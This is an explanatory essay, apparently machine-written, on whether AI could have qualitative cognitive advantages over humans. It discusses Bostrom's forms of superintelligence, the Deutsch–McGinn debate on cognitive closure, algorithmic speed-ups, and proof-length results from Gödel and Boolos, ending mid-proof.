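# Can AI Think in Ways Unaided Humans Cannot, and How Large Could the Gap Become?

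## What a qualitative advantage is and how a gap can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating, playing chess or proving theorems. Machines have beaten people at single tasks of this kind for decades, at first through speed and accuracy. A pocket calculator, for example, does the same sums as a clerk, but faster and without slips. By 2026 these tasks included research mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and others that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Such results raise the question of whether AI can do thinking that people could not do however long they worked at it and, if so, whether anything limits how far ahead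 it could get.

A *qualitative advantage* is an ability to do intellectual work that another mind cannot do in practice, even with much more time. A person with a pencil can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can, but nobody could forecast tomorrow's weather by hand before tomorrow. How much more time to allow is a matter of judgment, but the line falls somewhere between a task that takes a person ten times as long, which is still within reach, and one that would take a thousand lifetimes.

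### Speed, numbers and quality

Most discussion of the subject starts from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a software copy of a brain that runs a million times faster than the original and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton, 700,000 such people would be alive on MegaEarth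 at once.

Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind of higher quality than the best human minds. He explains it by comparing typical human minds with those of animals and of people with narrow deficits. A person with congenital amusia cannot recognize a simple tune, yet thinks normally in most other respects. General ability does not make up for the missing circuitry, and he infers that there may be other talents that every human lacks.

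Speed, numbers and quality suit different kinds of work. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a 2014 online reading group on the book, gives the example of searching the internet for a fact. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Speed helps most where each step has to wait for the one before. Adding workers helps where they can split a job into parts and check each part separately. According to Bostrom, quality matters most for problems whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can solve them piecemeal.

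Even for humans, it is uncertain how much adding scientists speeds up discovery. PhilGoetz, a commenter in the reading group, counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists. He found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the way science is organized, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one commenter who had worked on graphene said each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The comments did not settle which explanation is right, but under either one, MegaEarth would produce much less than a million times our output.

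Bostrom also distinguishes *direct reach*, what a mind can do itself, from *indirect reach*, what it can do by first building tools or better minds. All forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others. Humans share it too, provided they can eventually build a superintelligence, so a gap between people and AI is a gap in direct reach.

One participant in the reading group doubted that quality is separate from speed. A person can work through the steps of any computation by hand, so a quality superintelligence would seem only to finish sooner. Another participant answered that gradual gains in speed shorten every task gradually, while gradual gains in quality can shorten certain tasks suddenly. Suppose the best quick method for dividing a network guarantees a result within 20% of the ideal, and someone finds a quick method that guarantees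 10%. A customer who needs a result within 15% had no practical method before and now has an easy one. The host added that a person who can follow any procedure may still be unable to work out which procedure to follow.

### What machines have that brains lack

Bostrom expects large advantages mostly for physical reasons. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list, and these are the main entries.

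| Difference | Human brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Component speed | About 200 cycles a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 meters a second | 300 million meters a second |
| Largest volume that a signal can cross and recross in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic meters | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many as the owner can build and power |
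| Working memory | Four or five chunks | Larger, in Bostrom's view |
| Copying | Slow, and each child starts from nothing | Quick and exact, with skills intact |
| Editing | Very hard in living tissue | Easy to try, measure and undo |

The list also includes memory sharing between copies, and special-purpose modules for work such as engineering, comparable to the circuitry that makes vision effortless for people. Bostrom guessed in an earlier essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than speed or memory, though they are harder to predict.

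The ratio of ten million in the top row of the table is based on a chip's clock rate, which is not the speed at which an AI thinks. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an Nvidia A100 chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock ticks, to complete a matrix multiplication, the basic operation of current AI models. That is about 1,100 times faster than a neuron that fires 200 times a second, and a model needs many such multiplications in a row to produce one word. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), a supplement to a book on AI risk, arrives at a ratio of 10,000 by allowing a thousand transistor operations in sequence for each neural spike. The 10,000 figure describes what transistors could do in purpose-built circuits, while the 1,100 figure describes what a particular chip does. Both imply a big advantage in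 speed, but they don't measure the quality of thinking.

Working memory is more directly relevant to a qualitative advantage. It is the handful of items that a person can hold in mind and relate to one another at once. Bostrom suggests that a machine with more of it might immediately grasp relationships that people can only work out slowly. The host of the reading group was not sure why this was so clear. She pointed out that people can already use paper if working memory only keeps information available for reference, and she saw no special reason for machines to be much better at actively working with several ideas at once.

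A commenter framed the doubt in terms of how fast mental work grows with the number of items, n. If the mind compares every item with every other, the work grows as n². If it tries every ordering of the items, the work grows as n! (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to n). Going from five items to nine then takes about three times as much work under n² and about 3,000 times as much under n!. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of growth at that rate would expand a five-item memory to 500,000 items under n², but only to fourteen under n!.

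Nobody knows which rule describes human thought. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which in its standard form compares each piece of text with every other piece. This is the case that needs less computation, and these models can process whole books at once. We don't yet know whether that is more like holding a book in mind or consulting very good notes.

### Four things "qualitatively different" can mean

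People who say that AI could think in a qualitatively different way may be making any of these claims:

- No human could ever have the thought, with any amount of time, teaching or paper. Such a mind is *cognitively closed* to the thought. The physicist David Deutsch denies that humans are closed to anything explainable.
- No human could get to it in a lifetime. A proof of ten billion lines, read at one line a second without sleep, takes 317 years.
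- Humans would not find it but could follow it. A chess player may never consider a certain sacrifice, and still see the point once a machine has played out the next ten moves.
- The machine does the same thinking better, with fewer errors or in less time, as the calculator does.

Evidence that people were unlikely to find an idea is not evidence of closure, which would mean they cannot understand it. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for fifty years, and they can read the proof. This is good evidence that people were unlikely to find the proof, but it is evidence against closure for that theorem. Doing the same kind of thinking better is a qualitative advantage only when the difference is so large that extra time no longer makes up for it.

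### Finding, checking and understanding

Finding an answer, checking it and understanding it are different achievements. For example, someone can *find* two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, until the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. *Checking* the answer takes one multiplication. Someone *understands* why the answer is 83 and 97 if they notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², and that a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), which here gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). They can then use the same idea on other numbers.

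With larger numbers, finding factors becomes far harder than checking them. A patient person can multiply two 300-digit primes by hand with 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which would take about 25 hours at one per second, plus time for the additions. To recover the primes from the product by trial division, the same person would need more than 10²⁹⁰ attempts. Better methods exist, but nobody could carry them out by hand. A machine that found the two primes would be far better than this person at finding factors but hardly better at checking them. It might also have found them through a search that involved no idea worth understanding.

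Few problems have answers as easy to check as factoring does. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao, a mathematician, expects verification to become the bottleneck as AI makes ideas easy to generate. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study is more concerned about understanding. He told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that mathematicians who rely on AI risk losing their direct experience of understanding. A field could then accumulate correct results while fewer people know why they are true.

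### Compared with whom?

The size of a gap also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An *unaided human* works without computers, AI or a research community. A person with tools has some or all of these, and science as a whole has every specialist, library and laboratory, along with centuries to work in. An unaided human has no realistic chance of factoring a 30-digit product of two large primes. The same person can do it in a few seconds with a laptop and free software, using a machine and a method that science as a whole invented.

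Writers on superintelligence do not agree on a baseline. Bostrom's "human baseline" is a typical adult with the information sources and technology of a rich country, so it already includes tools. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading group notes, describes the higher mark in his scheme, where one AI system is as capable as all of human civilization. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at large organizations of humans. Big companies might already count as superintelligent compared with one person, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* allows this only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than today's human groups. The host of the reading group found that awkward because it sets a fixed threshold for individuals and a moving one for groups.

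The middle baseline, a person with tools, is meaningful only if the tools are specified. If they include the AI system under test, the person can do whatever the system does, and the measured gap disappears.

### Rulers

Even with the task and the baseline settled, researchers can measure a gap in several ways.

| Ruler | What it compares | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Time ratio | How long each side needs for the same result | One side never finishes |
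| Win rate | The share of contests that each side wins | One side wins nearly all of them |
| Position in the human range | The share of people whom the machine outperforms | The machine passes the best person |
| Problems solved | Which tasks each side completes at all | The answer depends on who chose the tasks |

In chess, Elo ratings partly overcome the limit on win rates by linking very unequal players through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. The set of problems each side solves is the closest measure of a qualitative advantage, because it shows what one side cannot do at all.

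The choice of ruler can change the verdict completely. Suppose a machine gets each step of a job right 99.9% of the time and a person 99% of the time:

- On one step, the machine leads by 0.9 percentage points.
- On a job of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, it succeeds 37% of the time and the person 0.004%, a ratio of about 8,500.

The same compounding applies to time. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* considers a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each step. The programmer takes four times as long to finish, though neither weakness is worse than a factor of two. The 8,500 figure is an extreme case because people can correct their errors as they go, but long projects do magnify small differences.

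The size of an improvement can depend on the task used to measure it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked how much smarter a computer becomes when its power doubles. It might compute twice as many square roots in the same time, but each doubling might extend its weather forecasts by only a fixed number of days. Nothing about the computer determines which task is the right measure.

### Kelly's objection

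In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that such measures cannot be combined into one. He thinks intelligence has no single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter. Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He also holds that every dimension of intelligence is finite, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already near the top.

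*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparisons can still be meaningful. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, and so is better at center field. When one side leads on every dimension, no one has to decide how to weigh them. A reader objected that people know the component skills of center field but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, and it means that any claim of an overall lead in intelligence is provisional.

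The argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because a general system may well lose to a specialized machine at every task and still beat people at all of them. A lead also doesn't have to be general to matter. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system far ahead of humans in only one or a few fields, and *If Anyone Builds It* maintains that strong superiority on one or two dimensions could be enough for a decisive advantage. Kelly himself expects AI to bring new modes of thought and to solve problems that human intelligence alone cannot, which amounts to a qualitative advantage. He objects instead to ranking whole minds on one scale, and he seems right about that, because a claim about a gap needs to name the task.

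### What "unbounded" means

A gap is *unbounded* if it eventually exceeds any given size, however slowly it grows. If an AI system's lead grew with the logarithm of its effective compute, it would have no ceiling, but it would gain only one unit each time compute grew tenfold. At the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade and the lead would grow by ten units. If the lead grew in proportion to compute instead, it would also grow ten-billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues consider either pattern possible, and anything in between. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about AI, told Kelly that he expected something like the slow pattern, with each new level of ability taking exponentially more effort. A bounded gap can still open very fast before it stops growing. Physics presumably puts some ceiling on any real machine, so the practical question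 is whether that ceiling is close enough to matter.

A task's *headroom*, the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible, limits how large a lead on that task can be. An unbounded lead on one task therefore doesn't imply a large lead on another. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because a careful ten-year-old can draw every game against any opponent.

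## Philosophical arguments about thoughts closed to humans

The strongest claim about a gap between minds is that humans are cognitively closed to some thoughts. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, usually in discussions of consciousness or extraterrestrials rather than AI. Deutsch rejects it, while Colin McGinn, Jerry Fodor, Noam Chomsky and Thomas Nagel hold that some truths are, or may well be, closed to us.

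### The case that no thought is closed

The case starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, now known as a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if someone writes the other's rules on its tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, because each step involves only looking at a symbol, consulting the table and writing. The argument then runs:

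1. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation.
2. An AI's thinking is a computation.
3. So a person can carry out any thinking that an AI can do, and the two differ only in speed and memory.
4. Tools can make up differences in speed and memory.
5. So an AI can understand nothing that a person with tools could not.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The argument only requires AI to be a computer, so it doesn't matter whether the human brain is one too.

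Deutsch gives his version in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we would still fail to understand with as much speed and memory as we wanted, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers that an appeal to the supernatural, no better than believing the Greek myths.

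In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why the same should hold for AI with the full range of human abilities. In part of his answer, Deutsch considers whether some concepts might require a special organ that humans lack. He says any such organ must work as a computer that exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so a person born without the organ could have the device fitted instead.

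That answer allows for extensive changes to the brain. A person whose brain was expanded piece by piece might eventually be able to understand anything, yet still be unable to explain it to someone whose brain had stayed the same. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a 2025 critique of Deutsch, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it would not show that the original human was universal.

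The charge of supernaturalism is too quick, because something no human can explain may still have an explanation. Fodor, who was on the other side of the debate, raised a similar worry in "Too hard for our kind of mind", his London Review of Books review of McGinn, when he asked how an explanation of consciousness that only God can understand differs from no explanation at all. There may be no way to tell the difference in God's case, but there would be with an AI. Suppose a machine had a theory of turbulence that no physicist could follow, and used it to forecast gusts and design quieter aircraft. People could check the forecasts and measure the noise. Deutsch could answer that the machine might have only a huge collection of rules of thumb, but that would become less believable each time the theory worked in conditions unlike any the machine had encountered before.

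Deutsch's argument is stronger when he asks for a reason to think a particular thing is beyond human understanding. He told Patel that mathematicians have such a reason for undecidable propositions, because they can prove that no procedure settles them. A feeling that it would be arrogant to expect to understand everything is not such a reason. The proven limits also apply to every computer, so they create no gap between people and AI.

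### Running a program and understanding it

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5, where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. A person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years per word, and would learn nothing about the subject of the sentence. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing the language. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese, but even if it does, the man still doesn't.

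Deutsch believes in both the universality of computers and, as a separate claim, *explanatory universality*, which says that people can understand anything that can be explained. He thinks this ability arrives all at once, as universality does in computers. But the analogy with computers gives explanatory universality only a little support, because a computer runs programs that someone else supplies, while a person who explains something new has to come up with the explanation. The claim therefore needs support of its own.

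A monkey with an unimaginably fast universal computer would know that it wanted bananas but have no idea what program to run to get them. People would do much better with the same machine, but they too would be limited by the programs they could think of.

In principle, a person could get around this by trying every possible program, shortest first, giving each one a little more running time on every round, and keeping the first whose output passes a test. But there are 2³⁰⁰ programs that are 300 bits long, the length of about 38 characters of text. That is roughly 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Universality therefore guarantees that people would eventually find any answer that a program can produce and they can check, but it implies almost nothing about what they could find in a lifetime, or in the lifetime of the universe.

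Memory raises a separate difficulty. Turing's machine has an endless tape, unlike any brain or laptop. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is true of storage, but understanding also depends on how much a person can relate at once. Few people can follow the grammatical sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" by ear. On paper, a reader can split it into three facts: the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Writing the sentence down allows full understanding in this case because the reader can hold each fact in mind, and also the whole sentence once they have sorted it out.

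It is an open question whether every idea can be broken into smaller parts like this. *Are human brains universal*, a forum post that leans towards Deutsch's view, accepts that an AI with a larger working memory might learn abstractions too large to fit in human brains. Mathematicians get around their own memory limits by reasoning with a single word, such as "manifold", in place of pages of definitions. This has worked remarkably well so far, but nobody has shown that it must always work.

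### Why people differ

Patel challenged Deutsch on the claim that every healthy person can understand anything, since some people understand so much more than others. He cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level. People at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip, which raises the question of whether they could explain quantum computing.

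Deutsch accepts that brain damage can put some tasks out of reach, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many people for brain damage to explain. He attributes the other cases to software, meaning a person's knowledge, interests and ways of thinking, and he allows that software can be genetic without being fixed. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Relatives of his who had to emigrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, people who can't read a license are in effect living in a different culture, and they could learn ours.

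Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies leave countless things uncontrolled. He suggested that parents might respond unconsciously to some trait that twins share, and that how they treat a child at three or four might determine the child's IQ. Patel objected that researchers must then have missed a trait that parents reliably pick up on. Nobody can rule out Deutsch's suggestion, but it would fit almost any result, and he criticizes claims that some problem is beyond us for the same reason.

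Evidence from twin studies is a bigger problem for Deutsch's account of IQ than for universality. A slow computer can be as universal as a fast one, and someone who needed 400 years to learn quantum computing would still be a universal explainer, though they would die before finishing. One commenter on *Are human brains universal* asked readers to imagine devoting their whole lives to a single theorem of Terence Tao's, with experts always on call, and doubted that any of them would fail to understand it. Another thought it clear that geniuses understand things the vast majority of people cannot. If differences in learning speed are partly innate, some ideas would already take some people longer than a lifetime to learn, and there is no obvious reason why the fastest human learner should be the limit.

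Deutsch's notion of software is also very broad. He guesses that rearranging an ape's neurons in enough detail could give it a fully human mind. If rewiring on that scale counts as new software, then "humans can understand anything" may mean only that someone could rewire a human brain into one that can.

### The case for closure

Chomsky divides the things that puzzle us into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he bases this distinction on the view that people do science with a particular set of mental abilities, a "science forming faculty". Like any other product of evolution, this faculty can do some things and not others, so he regards it as a truism that it has limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection would not have favored brainpower that our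 ancestors did not need.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argued that every finite mind, whether evolved or built, has an internal structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that we are "unequipped to think". He called this *epistemic boundedness*. By the same reasoning, there would be thoughts an AI could not think, though not necessarily the same ones that are closed to us.

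Fodor also explained why universal computation doesn't remove the limit. Logicians have shown that a few basic operations can be combined into computations of any complexity, but it doesn't follow that a real mind could build those combinations by learning from experience. He was criticizing psychologists who hoped to explain the whole mind by association, but the point also applies to step 5 of the argument for universality. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) lists limits other than missing concepts that could keep a mind from reaching a hypothesis. One is a limit on abduction, the step from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. Such a limit would stop people from finding an idea, but not necessarily from understanding it once an AI had found it.

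The standard definition of closure comes from McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that theory. McGinn's example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind could notice that iron rusts and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would always baffle it even though nothing in that world is miraculous.

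McGinn believes that the explanation of consciousness is closed to humans. He thinks some natural property of the brain must produce consciousness, but that neither introspection nor brain science can lead us to that property. He concedes that the long failure to find it proves little. He also argues that a theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would have to convey what that experience is like, which he assumes no human can conceive. This argument will not persuade readers who think a theory could explain an experience without conveying what it is like.

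In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues by analogy that some truths may be closed to humans. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand some truths that other adults can, and there might be beings who can likewise understand truths that we cannot. Edward replies in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) that the analogy only explains why this seems plausible, and doesn't answer philosophers who think they have reasons to reject it. Nagel counts Donald Davidson among them, since Davidson denied that another language could state a truth that ours cannot.

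Edward offers a different case, in which a child who knows how to play chess asks why a player has resigned. The adults explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept involved, such as king, move and checkmate, but cannot follow the explanation, and tests show that this will never change. So even if Davidson is right about language, a superior being might state a truth entirely in our words and we might still be unable to understand it. Because Edward stipulates that the child will never improve, his story shows that such a limit is coherent but leaves open whether healthy adults have one. Arguments that use familiar concepts but are too intricate for anyone to follow are a more likely problem with AI than alien concepts.

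### What tools can do

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that some things may in principle be forever beyond human understanding. But he objects that McGinn considers only naked brains, without the tools people think with. A naked brain probably cannot grasp long division, let alone calculus, and people manage both by doing much of the work on paper. Dennett therefore argues that finding the outer limits of human thought requires looking at what people can do with the newest tools, which he says McGinn hardly does.

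Dennett also finds McGinn's comparison with monkeys, which cannot grasp the concept of an electron, unconvincing. Monkeys aren't baffled by electrons because they can't understand the questions about them either, whereas people do understand the questions about consciousness. To make closure convincing, Dennett says, McGinn should produce a creature that definitely understands a question but cannot understand the answer. This is a fair demand in the case of consciousness. But questions that people cannot even frame would not baffle anyone, so our not being baffled is no evidence that there are no such questions.

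He adds that Chomsky and Fodor credit people with the capacity to understand infinitely many sentences, and asks why these would not include the ones that answer the hard questions. One possible reason, illustrated by the sentence about the mouse, is that someone can know all the rules of a language and still lose track of a sentence, and an answer might be millions of words long.

Boudry and colleagues reply in more detail. They distinguish never arriving at an accurate theory of some part of the world from having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively, two failures that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. For example, mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

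Quantum mechanics is their main example. It describes a physical state with complex numbers, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each result, and it predicts experiments extremely well. The physicist Richard Feynman nevertheless said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists develop a feel for the theory. Beginners have to trust the calculation, but experts can often estimate the answer beforehand, or sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. If understanding means grasping an idea well enough to use it elsewhere, these experts understand a good deal of quantum mechanics, even if they can't picture it.

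Metaphors help people understand unfamiliar ideas, and people can build one metaphor on another. The idea that the planets orbit the sun once seemed absurd. Newton made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired horizontally from a very high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Physicists have since replaced Rutherford's model, but students still use it as a first step towards the modern theory.

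The third kind of help is the division of labor. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, a particle detected with a giant accelerator, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community does. They also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, who evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

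All this makes a sudden barrier unlikely. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to appear gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last. They put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could bring us closer to solving a given mystery.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to consider the human mind alone or together with its tools and collaborators. McGinn writes about a type of mind, while Dennett and Boudry et al. include the tools and collaborators. Including them makes the optimists' case much easier, but one of the tools might be a machine with a theory that no person could follow. Science as a whole, including the machine, might then be said to understand a theory that no human understands. Division of labor can have the same result without AI. A thousand specialists could each check one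 chapter of a proof and together confirm that it is right, while none of them could say why the theorem is true.

A large gap is also possible if people never reach a point where they have to stop but find each new idea harder than the last. If each idea takes people ten times as much effort as the one before, and takes an AI only twice as much, the AI will soon be far ahead.

### In principle and in practice

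Nobody has identified a thought that humans could never have, and argument alone may never identify one. Boudry and colleagues quote Dennett's later remark that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has begun the kind of inquiry that might answer it. AI could provide a different kind of evidence, because a machine might have such a thought without any person needing to have it. The evidence would be a theory that kept working in new situations but that able students failed to learn after many years of good explanations. This would still not be conclusive, because a better teacher might succeed.

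Deutsch may be right about what is possible in principle, since no one has found a barrier that would stop people with unlimited time, paper and brain improvements. But all three are limited for real people. Studying 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 50 years adds up to 100,000 hours. An explanation that takes 200,000 hours to learn is open to humans in Deutsch's sense, but no one will understand it unless somebody finds a shorter way to explain it.

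## Mathematical results on how much a better idea can save

Mathematicians can work out how much a better idea saves in calculations and formal proofs, and for some tasks the saving has no upper limit.

### Better methods of calculation

Suppose a company wants to find the duplicates in a list of a billion customer names. The obvious method compares every name with every other, which takes on the order of n² steps for n names, or 10¹⁸ here. A better method sorts the list so that duplicates end up side by side, then reads through it once. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. It takes about n log₂ n steps, or 30 billion, which is 33 million times fewer. At a billion steps a second, the obvious method takes about 32 years and the better one about 30 seconds.

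The ratio between the two methods is n divided by log₂ n, which grows without limit. The better method is about 100 times faster on a thousand names and 25 billion times faster on a trillion. Faster hardware is a poor substitute for a better method. A computer a million times slower that sorted the list first would still finish within a year.

Sorting illustrates the difference between gradual gains from speed and sudden gains from quality. Each doubling of speed halves the 32 years, and 25 doublings reduce it to 30 seconds. Sorting first achieves the same reduction in one step, but doesn't help with tasks that don't involve sorting. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that the distinction is less clear in practice. Going from n² to n log n looks like a gain in speed, but a program that used such a shortcut to search through possible designs or theorems might seem to have become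 cleverer. Speed can also improve quality, because someone who can repeat an experiment more often gets a more reliable answer.

A better method can even bring a task within reach of a person with only a pencil. Schoolchildren learn to find the largest number that divides two others by factoring both, which nobody can do by hand for typical 300-digit numbers. Euclid's method, which is about 2,300 years old, avoids factoring. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 1,071 and 462, the remainders are 147, 21 and 0, and the answer is 21, the last remainder before 0. Two 300-digit numbers need at most 1,500 divisions, which a patient person could finish in a few weeks. Someone who knows the method therefore has a qualitative advantage over an equally bright person who doesn't, at least until that person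 learns it.

Deutsch's argument for universality does not address such differences in efficiency. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that these differences also matter to philosophy, including debates about machine intelligence and mathematical knowledge.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Its length depends on the language and axioms available. First-order logic allows generalizations about things, such as "every number has a successor". Second-order logic also allows generalizations about properties of things, third-order logic about properties of properties, and so on.

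The logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving from arithmetic of one order to the next can shorten some proofs by any amount. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) states the result precisely. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements provable in arithmetic of a given order have no proof there of length g(l) or less, where l is the length of their shortest proof one order higher. If g(l) is 2ˡ, for example, a proof of length 100 can replace one longer than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

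A single new axiom can have a similar effect. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of first-order axioms for the whole numbers. One example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a shorter proof existed, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence by listing every shorter string of symbols and checking that none proves it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols. Anyone who adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can use the short argument instead.

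The drawback of these shorter proofs is that the stronger system assumes more. A person could check that an AI's short proof follows the system's rules without knowing whether the extra axioms are true.

### Boolos's curious inference

Gödel's sentences are about proofs themselves, which makes them rather artificial. In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that is easier to picture. It has five premises about a function f and a property D, here written for the whole numbers from 1 up:

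1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This is easy to see, since premises 4 and 5 give D to every whole number. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5).

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
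| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos is 2 raised to the power of 2, raised to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

Roughly speaking, a first-order proof has to apply premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that any such proof in a standard textbook system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, as Ketland (2025) recounts in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. That is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write the proof down even with one symbol on each atom.

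The second-order proof avoids the climb:

1. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of everything that belongs to all inductive sets.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D.
3. The first row of the table stays inside N, because it starts at 2 and each entry is the previous one plus 2.
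4. If row n stays inside N, so does row n + 1. It also starts at 2, and each later entry is f(n, the previous entry), which is an entry in row n.
5. So every row stays inside N. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

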